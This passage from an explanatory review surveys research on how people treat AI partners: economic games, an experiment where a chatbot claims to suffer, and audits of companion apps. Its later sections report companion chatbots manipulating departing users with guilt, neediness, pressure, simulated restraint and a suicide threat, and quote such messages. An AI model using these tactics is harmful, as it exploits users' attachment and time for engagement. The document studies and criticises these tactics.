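| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Americans trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person, but as second players they took advantage of it far more often than they did of a person. Second players knew that their partner had already cooperated, so they can't have been protecting themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, players could have defected out of caution, but even among Americans who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI.

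The Japanese second players also cooperated with the AI ten percentage points less often than with people. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out moderate exploitation of the AI. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States (*p* = 0.008 for both games together).

Japanese participants who exploited the AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. Only participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt, and they did so after the game, so the ratings can't show that expecting to feel guilty stopped others from exploiting it.

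The experiment compared two countries but did not test any cultural explanation for the difference between them. Karpus and colleagues mention Japanese religious traditions in which objects can have souls as a possible explanation, but they also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did.

The American results differ from those of Dvorak and colleagues, whose participants trusted ChatGPT less than a person but repaid its trust almost as well as a person's. How the researchers described the machines may account for both differences. Telling participants that an AI is sensitive to outcomes as people are could have raised their trust in it. The researchers also told them that the AI could earn points but didn't mention any person who would receive those points, so exploiting it may have felt harmless.

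The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues on machine earnings supports this account of exploitation. They also estimated how much extra weight people put on a partner's payoff after the partner had been kind to them. The extra weight was 0.13 for human partners, not significantly different for machines whose earnings went to a person, and close to zero for machines with no human beneficiary. This suggests that people reciprocate a machine's first cooperative move mainly when a person stands to gain.

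### Which responses differ on average

Zhou and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that people were less generous toward machines, but this drop did not extend to the kind of strategic choices that make up most bargaining. The table shows responses that bear on negotiation. Negative values mean that the response was lower toward machines.

| Response | Average gap (*g*) | Statistically significant |
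|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | Yes |
| Holding the partner responsible for outcomes | −0.51 | Yes |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | Yes |
| Rating the partner as likeable | −0.35 | Yes |
| Reporting trust in the partner | −0.11 | No |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | No |

The figure for strategic choices is compatible with Dvorak and colleagues' findings. It rests on 13 studies, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.01, which overlaps with most of the small differences they found. An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 700 people in each to detect a gap of 0.15 reliably, and few of the pooled studies came close. The category also mixes different games, so a large effect in one role, such as the one among American second players, can disappear in the average.

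People also seem fairly comfortable opposing a machine. They were more satisfied with a machine partner than a human partner in competitive interactions (0.49, from six studies), but there was no clear difference in cooperative ones. Haggling with a machine may spare people the awkwardness of disappointing somebody. If so, a machine's polite request for a concession would also be easier to turn down.

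### Rejecting a low offer

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers. Their explanation was that people have less reason to feel insulted by a machine's low offer if they don't think the machine acts intentionally. But *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a person.

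The inequality-aversion formula shows why one might expect people to accept less from a machine. Suppose a machine offers a responder *x* out of 10 dollars and keeps 10 − *x*. Let *w* be how much the responder cares about a dollar in the machine's hands, where 1 means as much as a dollar in a person's hands and 0 means not at all. When the offer leaves the responder behind, its value is

*U* = *x* − α × (*w*(10 − *x*) − *x*)

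Rejecting the offer is worth zero. The lowest acceptable offer is the one that makes *U* zero as well:

*x* = 10α*w* / (1 + α(1 + *w*))

A responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below 3.33 dollars from a person (*w* = 1). If a dollar in the machine's hands counts for half (*w* = 0.5), the threshold falls to 2 dollars. The machine then keeps 8 dollars, which count as 4, so the responder feels 2 dollars behind, and this cancels the 2 dollars gained. If the machine's money doesn't count at all (*w* = 0), the responder accepts any positive offer.

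The values of *w* here are invented, and the available measurements do not support a discount of this kind. Von Schenk and colleagues measured less concern for a machine's payoff than for a human's, but only when people were ahead of their partner. When people were behind, the weight they put on their partner's payoff was −0.07 for human partners and between −0.12 and 0.04 for the various machines, with no reliable difference. People seem to resent a machine that comes out ahead of them about as much as they would resent a person.

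These weights are also too small to explain why people reject low offers. A weight of −0.07 corresponds to α = 0.07 in the formula, which implies a lowest acceptable offer of about 0.6 out of 10. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment demanded a little over 4 from both humans and ChatGPT. Some of this gap may come from how the two experiments asked the question, but the gap suggests that responders do more than compare payoffs. They may want to punish someone who tried to treat them unfairly, or to uphold a rule about fair division.

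Niszczota and Antoniou looked for such a rule by asking 1,505 people in the United States how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game over 10 units of money. The proposer was either a person or a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion.

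For offers below half, participants considered it as appropriate to reject the language model as the person. This differs from the results of Sanfey and Borthakur, but the studies are not directly comparable, because those two measured what people did rather than what they considered appropriate. Borthakur and colleagues also used repeated rounds, in which people can reject an offer to influence the next one. Dvorak and colleagues measured single-round decisions with money at stake, and their participants' lowest acceptable offer was only 0.05 points higher for ChatGPT than for a person. The best current guess is that when a language model bargains for a person, people treat its low offers much as they would treat that person's own.

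A third group judged cases in which the language model was the responder. Participants found it about as appropriate for a model to reject a person's offer as for a human to do so. They apparently accept that a machine may insist on fair treatment for the person it represents. The experiment did not test whether they would accept a machine insisting on fair treatment for itself.

People were more critical when a model divided money and the recipient could not refuse. In a companion experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated splits of £10 in a dictator game. Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both humans and language models, but they rated it about 0.2 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1 when a model made it. They also gave the model lower ratings for every split that favoured the person it represented. Since even an equal split was rated lower, people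 were probably objecting in part to handing the decision to a machine at all.

### Offers that seem too generous

Niszczota and Antoniou found that participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half from a language model than from a person, by between 0.12 and 0.17 points on the same scale. The researchers had predicted a difference for low offers instead.

Their explanation is that participants were thinking of the person whose money the model was giving away. A model that offers 8 out of 10 leaves its user with 2, which the user may not have wanted. But rejecting the offer doesn't help the user, who then loses the 2 as well.

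Suspicion is another possible explanation. In studies of dealings between people, Andrew Vonasch and colleagues found that people sometimes turn down free money because they suspect a hidden drawback. An unusually generous offer from a machine might raise the same suspicion or look like a malfunction. The ratings fit any of these explanations. Researchers could separate them by telling responders that the user had approved the offer. This should remove the concern about fairness but not necessarily the suspicion.

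The pattern may reverse when people actually play. Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected generous offers from an AI less often than those from a person. People may think it right to refuse money that a machine offers by mistake, but still take it.

### Anger, promises and warmth

Anger can be an effective bargaining tactic between people. Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead reported in 2004 that negotiators conceded more to an opponent who seemed angry than to one who seemed happy. They used the anger to judge the least the opponent would accept and lowered their demands accordingly.

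Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch tried the same displays with computer agents in 2011. Participants knew they were negotiating with a program, but they too conceded more to anger than to happiness, whether the agent expressed the emotion in text or through a face. *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games* (Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross, 2023) notes several studies in which an artificial agent's emotional displays affected how much people cooperated with it.

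This human finding carried over to machines, and van Kleef's explanation suggests why. People can learn something from a program's display of anger without believing that it feels angry. A program can have a limit it will not go below, and anger is a plausible signal that the limit is near. But a plea based on suffering or need gives people little reason to help unless they believe it or react to it automatically.

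Promises and threats can also carry information, even when nothing enforces them. People generally cooperate more when they can talk during a repeated game. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) gave a learning algorithm called S# a way to exchange such messages with its partners. Von Schenk and colleagues describe S# as better than people at establishing and maintaining cooperation with human partners.

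Repetition probably matters a great deal, because over many rounds a partner can check whether the algorithm does what it said and can expect retaliation for cheating. A single round has neither safeguard, and the American trust-game results suggest that many people would accept a machine's promise to cooperate and then exploit the machine. Even in repeated play, however, the bots studied by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues lost their advantage once participants knew they were bots.

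*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. People saw AI systems as warmer when the systems' goals matched human interests, and as more competent when the systems worked without human direction. In a prisoner's dilemma, perceived warmth and competence both predicted how willing participants were to cooperate with an AI player.

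These results don't show that friendly wording would win concessions, because a chatbot can sound warm without sharing its user's interests. If people judge warmth mainly by whose interests a system serves, a friendly tone may do little to help a machine that bargains for the other side. A test of this would have a language model make the same offers in every negotiation and vary only the warmth of its messages.

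Hsieh and colleagues had 70 people in Glasgow play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with an expressive face, which they kept neutral. The experimenter told participants that Cozmo's memory and data would be erased if it lost. Higher scores also gave participants a better chance of winning a shopping voucher, so helping the robot could lower that chance.

The researchers varied how much the game rewarded cooperation, using an index proposed by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. The index divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the best and worst individual payoffs. In one version, mutual cooperation earned 7 coins each, mutual defection 1 each, a lone defector 10 and a lone cooperator nothing, for an index of (7 − 1) / (10 − 0) = 0.6. In the other, mutual cooperation earned 6 each and mutual defection 4, for an index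 of 0.2. Participants cooperated more in the first version during the early rounds, but the difference over the whole game was not significant.

Cozmo made ten cooperative and ten selfish moves in random order. Participants still tended to cooperate after it cooperated and defect after it defected. They were more generous than this only when their own scores were already high. The threat to the robot's memory did not lead them to cooperate unconditionally, but every participant played under that threat, so the experiment can't show whether they would have treated Cozmo worse without it.

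## An AI that says it suffers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT usually deny having feelings when asked. Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola instructed one to say that it had feelings, then offered people money to hurt it. Most participants did not believe that it could suffer, but many still turned down the money.

### Three rounds and two buttons

The AI Harm Game experiment has appeared in two versions, *Reluctance to Harm AI* and *Moral Concern for AI*. Caviola described the procedure in PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*. Participants first chatted with a modified ChatGPT so they knew the system was intelligent. Throughout the study, the chatbot claimed to be conscious and to suffer.

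Participants then played three rounds, pressing one of two buttons in each to harm the AI or not. Harming it earned them an extra five cents each time. Participants read in the instructions that a harmed AI would simulate suffering and receive negative feedback, and that, according to experts, nobody could rule out that it might actually suffer.

The model wrote its replies during the game. When a participant harmed it, it described its pain vividly and pleaded for the harm to stop. When a participant spared it, it expressed gratitude and relief. The researchers had also instructed the model not to experience true suffering, in case it could, and didn't tell participants about this instruction. Nobody knows whether such an instruction would make any difference.

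In this game, the AI pleads with participants to stop because of the pain it describes. It does this only after a participant has pressed the "harm" button, so participants made their first-round choice knowing what the AI claimed about itself but without having seen it beg. Only choices in the second and third rounds can show how people respond to the plea.

The set-up resembles Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Caviola points out that nobody in the AI Harm Game told participants to do harm; the only pressure came from the money.

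### What changed between the versions

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 394, from the online panel Prolific | 498, in the United States |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Rounds in which participants harmed the AI | 1.8 of 3 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Share of choices that harmed the AI | 60% | 47% |

Participants harmed the AI less often in the later version, but the sample and the model both changed, so the cause is unclear. The sample may explain part of the difference, because older participants in the later version were more reluctant to harm the AI. Caviola describes that version's sample as representative of the US population, and people on online panels tend to be younger than that.

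An average of 1.4 rounds could mean that nearly half the participants harmed the AI every time and the rest never did, or that most harmed it once or twice. The later version found that harming declined as the game went on, so at least some participants changed their behaviour.

The pleas could explain the decline, but so could curiosity. Some people may have pressed "harm" in the first round to see what would happen and lost interest once they knew. Comparing participants who read a plea with those who read a thank-you would not show which explanation is right, because the two groups had already made different choices.

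Women were also more reluctant to harm the AI, while participants who scored higher on measures of selfishness and psychopathy were more willing. These differences may be small, since in a sample of 498 even a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant. The link with selfishness could mean only that some people wanted the five cents more. The link with psychopathy, which involves a lack of empathy and remorse, is more informative because it suggests that concern about doing harm influenced the choices. That link would be hard to explain if people had pressed buttons at random or misunderstood the rules.

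### The price of sparing the AI

Participants in the later version spared the AI in 1.6 of 3 rounds on average. At five cents a round, they gave up about 8 of the 15 cents they could have earned by harming it.

Each choice shows only whether sparing the AI was worth more or less than five cents to that person in that round, so the results don't show that people valued it at 8 cents. Sparing the AI was worth at least five cents in 53% of choices, which puts the median value at five cents or slightly more. The average must be at least 0.53 × 5, or about 2.7 cents a round, assuming that nobody would have paid to harm the AI. The choices set no upper limit on the average, because a person who would have given up 100 dollars made the same choice as one who would have given up six cents.

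Caviola says that when the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger bonus, participants were more willing to harm the AI. Some of them therefore valued sparing it at more than five cents but less than the larger bonus. He did not say how large that bonus was or how much behaviour changed, so his account does not show how quickly the reluctance weakens as the bonus rises.

Even a sacrifice of five cents is more than the inequality-aversion model predicts, since the AI has no earnings. In the money games of von Schenk and colleagues, where the costs were different, people rarely gave up money for a machine when nobody received what it earned. But the machine in those games only received money, whereas the AI in the AI Harm Game talked, and the instructions described the selfish choice as harming it. People may be more willing to give up money to avoid hurting a machine than to enrich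 one.

### Doubting the pain but sparing the AI

Participants in the first version rated the AI's capacity to suffer on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to humans). The average was 9.5 before the game and 15.1 after it, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025). In the interview, Caviola said that most participants chose zero or very close to it both times. Surveys of the public find similar doubts about whether AI systems can feel.

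Caviola concludes that participants considered more than whether they would cause suffering. When he and Allen asked why they had held back, many said that harming the AI was "just wrong", that it reflected bad character or that it could be part of a broader tendency to harm others. He recalls that participants typically said the AI probably could not suffer, but they did not want to be the type of person who would do such a thing. On this account, people were protecting their self-image, much as a giver in a dictator game may share to avoid feeling stingy.

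These explanations are the best evidence that the same people doubted the suffering and still refused to cause it. The averages alone can't show this. If most ratings are near zero and the mean is 9.5, a minority must have given much higher ratings. In the first version, participants spared the AI in 40% of choices, and in principle most of those choices could have come from that minority. Checking this would require comparing each participant's rating with their choices.

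Someone who strongly doubts that the AI can suffer might also spare it as a precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant sees a 2% chance that the AI can suffer and would pay $5 to spare a being that certainly could. Avoiding the risk is then worth 10 cents to them (0.02 × $5), twice the bonus they would give up. With a bonus this small, even a slight suspicion that the AI can suffer is enough to justify sparing it. The instructions encouraged that suspicion by telling participants what experts could not rule out.

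Calum Chace, one of the interviewers, suggested that participants might have changed their minds about the AI when they faced the choice. The small rise in the ratings is consistent with some change of mind. But participants gave their second rating after the game, when those who had spared the AI had a reason to see it as more capable of suffering. Their decision to spare it could therefore have caused the higher ratings, rather than resulted from a change of mind.

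### The same text, written in advance

Participants could have pressed "not harm" simply because reading a plea for mercy is unpleasant. Someone who values their time at 12 dollars an hour would give up five cents to avoid 15 seconds of unpleasant reading, whatever they thought about the AI.

To test this explanation, the researchers told participants in a separate condition that the AI had written its responses before the study began, so pressing a button only determined which text appeared. Caviola compares this to turning to a page in a choose-your-own-adventure book. Everything else stayed the same, including the bonus. In this condition, he says, people were "completely willing to harm".

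He gave no figures, but if the rate of harming rose from about half to close to 100%, the effect was very large. Participants in the new condition faced the same kind of unpleasant text and took the money, so the text can't explain the reluctance in the original game. Their willingness to take the money also makes it unlikely that five cents was too little to bother with.

Participants also reported a much stronger feeling of having interacted with "someone" in the live game than in the pre-written one. Caviola concludes that people need to feel that someone is there and that their actions affect it, even if they do not think it is conscious. This fits the "computers are social actors" hypothesis.

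Telling people that the text was pre-written changed their sense of having company, but it also removed any chance of hurting the AI, since no system was reacting to the button or receiving negative feedback. A participant who spared the live AI as a precaution would have had no reason to do so here. The comparison therefore shows that people care whether something is responding to them, but it can't separate politeness toward a conversation partner from concern about a small risk of real suffering.

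Participants may also have wanted to look good to the researchers, which could have influenced the results. A button that harms an AI and a warning about what experts cannot rule out both make the study look like a test of character. The warning is much less persuasive when the text is pre-written, so participants trying to make a good impression might behave differently in the two conditions. Von Schenk and colleagues found little sign of people trying to make a good impression in their money games, but nothing in those games suggested that the selfish choice was cruel.

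### Whether the plea made a difference

In the conditions that Caviola describes, the researchers varied the size of the bonus and whether the responses were live, but not what the AI said or whether it spoke at all. The game therefore shows that people are reluctant to harm a responsive AI that says it suffers. It does not show that the AI's claim causes this reluctance, since people might have spared it just as often if it had given a neutral reply such as "noted".

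The AI also reacted to both choices. Participants who pressed "not harm" avoided a plea and received a warm thank-you, and either could have motivated the choice. To separate these motives, a study would need to randomly assign the reply to each button. Participants who pressed "harm" would see a plea, a neutral acknowledgement, a statement that the AI did not mind, or no reply. The reply to "not harm" would vary separately between gratitude and a neutral sentence. If harming fell equally fast across the rounds in every group, the replies would not be responsible for the decline. Another group could see buttons labelled "A" and "B" to test how much of the reluctance comes from the word "harm".

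Two other studies varied whether an AI expressed emotion, but their evidence on this point is what people said, not what they gave up. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy on Human Prosocial Behavior Toward Chatbots* (2025), participants dealt with chatbots that differed in how human they appeared and whether they expressed emotion, then explained why they would help or comfort them. Thirty-eight participants whose chatbot expressed emotion said this had aroused their sympathy and made them want to offer emotional support. Thirty-five whose chatbot had a human identity said they had imagined themselves in its position. Only nine people, all of whom had met the version with every human-like feature, said they comforted it because it felt like a real human being.

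These answers suggest that an expression of sadness can arouse sympathy even when people do not mistake the chatbot for a person, but they are weak evidence that it changes behaviour. Only people whose chatbot looked sad could mention its sadness as a reason, so the counts would differ even if people whose chatbot showed no emotion were equally willing to help.

The other study, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024), measured how wrong people thought it would be to harm an AI. The researchers gave 1,163 participants descriptions of AI systems that varied independently in 11 features, to estimate the effect of each one. All 11 made harming the AI seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from four social features: expressing emotion, recognising emotion in others, cooperating and making moral judgements.

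Expressing emotion therefore seems to increase moral concern, at least for an AI that people only imagine. But Ladak and colleagues also suggest that people may give an AI the greatest consideration only if it has good intentions, because they often see AI as threatening. The AI in the Harm Game pleaded when harmed and was grateful when spared. An AI that responded to harm with threats or accusations would also be expressing emotion, but people might be much less reluctant to harm it again.

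## Companion chatbots that ask users to stay

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, answer a user's goodbye with a plea, an accusation or a hint that something interesting is coming. These messages are requests for the user's time, and companies that earn more from longer chats benefit when the user stays.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp recorded messages in which commercial apps asked users to stay, then tested them in experiments. Unlike the AI Harm Game, these experiments assigned messages to participants at random, so the results can show which appeals keep people chatting longest.

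### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

A chatbot can respond to a goodbye only if the user says one. Between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye, depending on the data set, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). On some apps, more than half did after longer conversations.

The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps and recorded the replies. They call these 1,200 "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real, since the researchers picked the goodbyes from a prepared list and sent each one after only four exchanges. Two coders then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The examples come from the Harvard Gazette.

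| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | The chatbot offers to show the user a selfie it took today | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
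| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have counted under more than one tactic.

Five of the apps used these tactics, in 37% of their replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the average to 31%. An earlier version of the study gave 43%, and the reason for the change is unclear.

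The companies may not have planned all of these messages. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character with a jealous or possessive personality might object to a goodbye on any platform. The audit took place before the end of May 2025, so the apps may behave differently now.

### Five ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments on US adults. They report a total of 3,300 people in their summary, but the final samples add up to 3,458.

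In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a ready-made goodbye and received one of six replies. The control group read "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." The other five groups each received a message based on a different tactic. The researchers did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, so Harvard Gazette is wrong to report that all six worked.

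A button for ending the conversation appeared after the reply. Participants could leave at once or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned 17 cents for each extra minute but did not know this beforehand. The table shows averages after the goodbye.

| Reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
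| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Neediness | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics significantly increased all three measures. The widely quoted claim that such messages increase engagement "up to 14 times" is based on the number of messages sent by the fear-of-missing-out group, whose members read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." They sent an average of 3.37 more messages than the control group, which is between 14 and 15 times the control group's average of 0.23. The ratio is so large because the control group wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages, 15 words and 82 seconds.

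The needy reply gained only 26 seconds, about the same as the remark that the user was leaving too soon. In the experiment by Bruttel and colleagues, by contrast, people who explained a need were more likely to get what they asked for. The two studies are hard to compare, because a person can plausibly need money, but a user may not believe that a chatbot needs company after 15 minutes.

Part of the effect may come from the habit of answering when somebody speaks, rather than from manipulation. The control reply closes the conversation, while the others invite an answer with a question, an objection or an unfinished remark. Researchers could measure how much of the increase comes from this habit by adding a group that receives an ordinary question, such as what the user is doing that evening.

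The second experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people, compared only the fear-of-missing-out message with the control reply. Half the participants had chatted for five minutes beforehand and half for 15. Those who received the message again stayed longer and wrote more messages and words. The length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference, so the tactic evidently does not depend on a long acquaintance. The same team ran both experiments, and there appears to be no independent replication yet.

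### Curiosity, anger and politeness

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked participants in the first experiment how curious, angry and guilty they had felt just after the reply, and how interested they had been in continuing for pleasure. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the reply's effect was due to each feeling. This involves testing whether the reply increased the feeling and whether people who felt it more also stayed longer or wrote more.

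Curiosity explained part of the increase in time spent, messages sent and words written after the chatbot's fear-of-missing-out message. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five tactics, but none of the increase in time. De Freitas and colleagues interpret the anger as reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is restricting their freedom. Angry participants apparently sent a quick protest and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

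In the second experiment, which used a 100-point scale, average curiosity was about 68 after the fear-of-missing-out message and between 50 and 52 after the control reply. Average enjoyment differed by less than two points. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the message made people more curious without making them expect a more pleasant chat.

Curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the extra time, though. In the second experiment, it accounted for an estimated 6 to 7 extra seconds and 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages. That is less than a tenth of the total effect, if the total was about as large as in the first experiment. The true share could be higher, because participants rated their feelings from memory and because curious participants also tended to report enjoyment, which makes the two hard to separate.

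Politeness may account for some of the rest. The researchers read 250 of the first experiment's conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had written at least one more message. They classed 43% of these participants as responding politely, and the share was 54% among those who had received the needy reply. Some reassured the chatbot while repeating that they had to go, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. The "computers are social actors" hypothesis predicts this politeness, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they had felt obliged to be polite.

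The needy reply also seems to have made people less curious, which shortened their stay. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants found the chatbot clingy. The abstract of De Freitas's April talk, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), makes the broader claim that curiosity does less to keep people engaged when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. The abstract calls this a cognitive defence but gives no figures.

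In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas argues that a message that hides its purpose should work best, and says that people are poor at detecting manipulation based on fear of missing out. His own data suggest that they do notice it to some extent, because participants in the third experiment rated all five messages, including the one based on fear of missing out, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

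### Staying to argue

When a companion chatbot asks a departing user to stay, the user may agree or may reply only to tell it to stop. De Freitas and colleagues' measures count both responses as engagement, although the user who objects has spent some time replying without granting the request.

In 75% of the 250 conversations, participants said again that they were leaving. One told the needy chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". This refusal made the plea look more successful because it added a message, nine words and a few seconds to the conversation. Among participants who wrote back, about a third reacted negatively to the restraint message and a fifth to the needy one.

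People who received the fear-of-missing-out message behaved more like donors, in that they granted the chatbot's request to say one more thing without knowing whether it would be worth hearing. All of those sampled showed curiosity, often with a short question such as "Sure what is it?", and only 4% reacted negatively. Across the whole group, messages averaged about five words, compared with about ten in the other groups.

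An app that earns money from user activity may profit as much from an argument as from a pleasant chat. A stricter measure of whether people agree to stay would record whether they took back their goodbye, or how long they stayed after they stopped objecting.

### What a pushy appeal costs the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. They read a user's goodbye and one of the chatbot's replies, then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. They also rated whether the company should be liable for the message and whether it deserved to be sued.

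| Reply | Intent to leave the app | Negative word of mouth | Liability | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control ("Okay. That's all for now") | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |
| Neediness | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Pressure to answer | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |

Participants reacted worst to restraint and neediness, which drew significantly higher ratings than the control on all four questions. Pressure to answer increased only the intent to leave and negative word of mouth. The fear-of-missing-out message made no significant difference to any rating. The remark about leaving too soon significantly raised only the liability rating (*p* = 0.029), and that result could easily be due to chance because the researchers made 20 comparisons with the control group.

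A needy chatbot seems to do its owner more harm than good. The needy reply kept people for only 26 extra seconds in the first experiment and raised their intent to leave the app by 24 points in the third. The fear-of-missing-out message gained three times as much time with no measurable drawback for the company, which gives companies a reason to prefer it.

Participants only reported what they intended to do, and none of them stood to lose a companion they cared about. Existing users might complain about a clingy chatbot but keep using it. The liability ratings are also hard to interpret, since even the neutral goodbye scored 58. Many participants may have been expressing a general view that AI companies should be held responsible for what their chatbots write.

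The first experiment led to a small amount of actual word of mouth. One participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on Reddit, where others described their own chatbots as clingy or possessive. One commenter said the chatbot resembled a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left.

### Appeals within longer relationships

A chatbot may need more than fifteen minutes to make anyone feel guilty. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could read the chatbots' actual words as well as hear users' memories of them.

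The companions coaxed users to keep talking, said they needed care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A user who has spent months with a companion has more reason to take such a threat seriously than a participant who has just met Jessie.

Chen and Hiniker show that some users receive much stronger appeals than those in the experiments. They cannot show how common these messages are, because they recruited through online communities and contacted people who had already posted about their experiences. They also had no comparison group to show whether the pleas made users stay. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports similar material, including a chatbot that referred to "the love that we shared". It argues that such claims keep people engaged by exploiting attachment and guilt.

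An app can also interrupt people who leave without saying goodbye. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the screens and features of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, and found design features in all five that serve the company at the user's expense. Each time a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to. Like a farewell plea, the pop-up encourages users to stay, but it doesn't need to claim any feelings. It also reaches the many users who leave without a goodbye, whom an audit of goodbyes would miss.

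### Disclosure and bans on emotional appeals

US states have proposed many bills on chatbots, most of which focus on disclosure, according to Karpas. New York's first law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours during long conversations (Mondaq, *State "Companion Bot" Laws*). China's draft rules of December 2025 targeted the length of conversations, with a mandatory reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use (Sofi, 2026, *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*).

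Telling users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely by itself to make farewell appeals less effective. De Freitas and colleagues told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI companion, and the appeals still kept them in the conversation longer. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing this does not change how they respond.

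A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates what chatbots may write to people under 18. The banned outputs include "emotional appeals", suggestions that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, and unprompted questions about feelings, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must also follow it for any user they have not confirmed to be an adult, and they risk penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

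The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots* reports that the industry group Tech:NYC called the law's wording vague, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Character.AI had already gone further, banning minors from its service in October 2025. Sofi notes that the company was facing lawsuits at the time over the suicides of teenagers who had used its chatbots, and that it left the design largely unchanged for adults.

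The New York law would almost certainly prohibit a chatbot from telling a child "Please don't leave, I need you!" Whether it covers "I want to say one more thing" is less clear, because that message expresses no emotion and claims no relationship. The law does not define "emotional appeals", and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that such broad wording could complicate enforcement. If regulators read the term narrowly, the law would ban the needy message, which kept adults in the chat for the shortest time in the experiment, but allow the one that kept them there longest.

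## Requests made outside the laboratory for help, money or acceptance

Requests to strangers show whether a machine can get help from people who have no relationship with it. When a robot asks a passer-by to hold a door, that person has not chosen the encounter, as the user of a companion app has, and can walk on.

### A robot at a locked door

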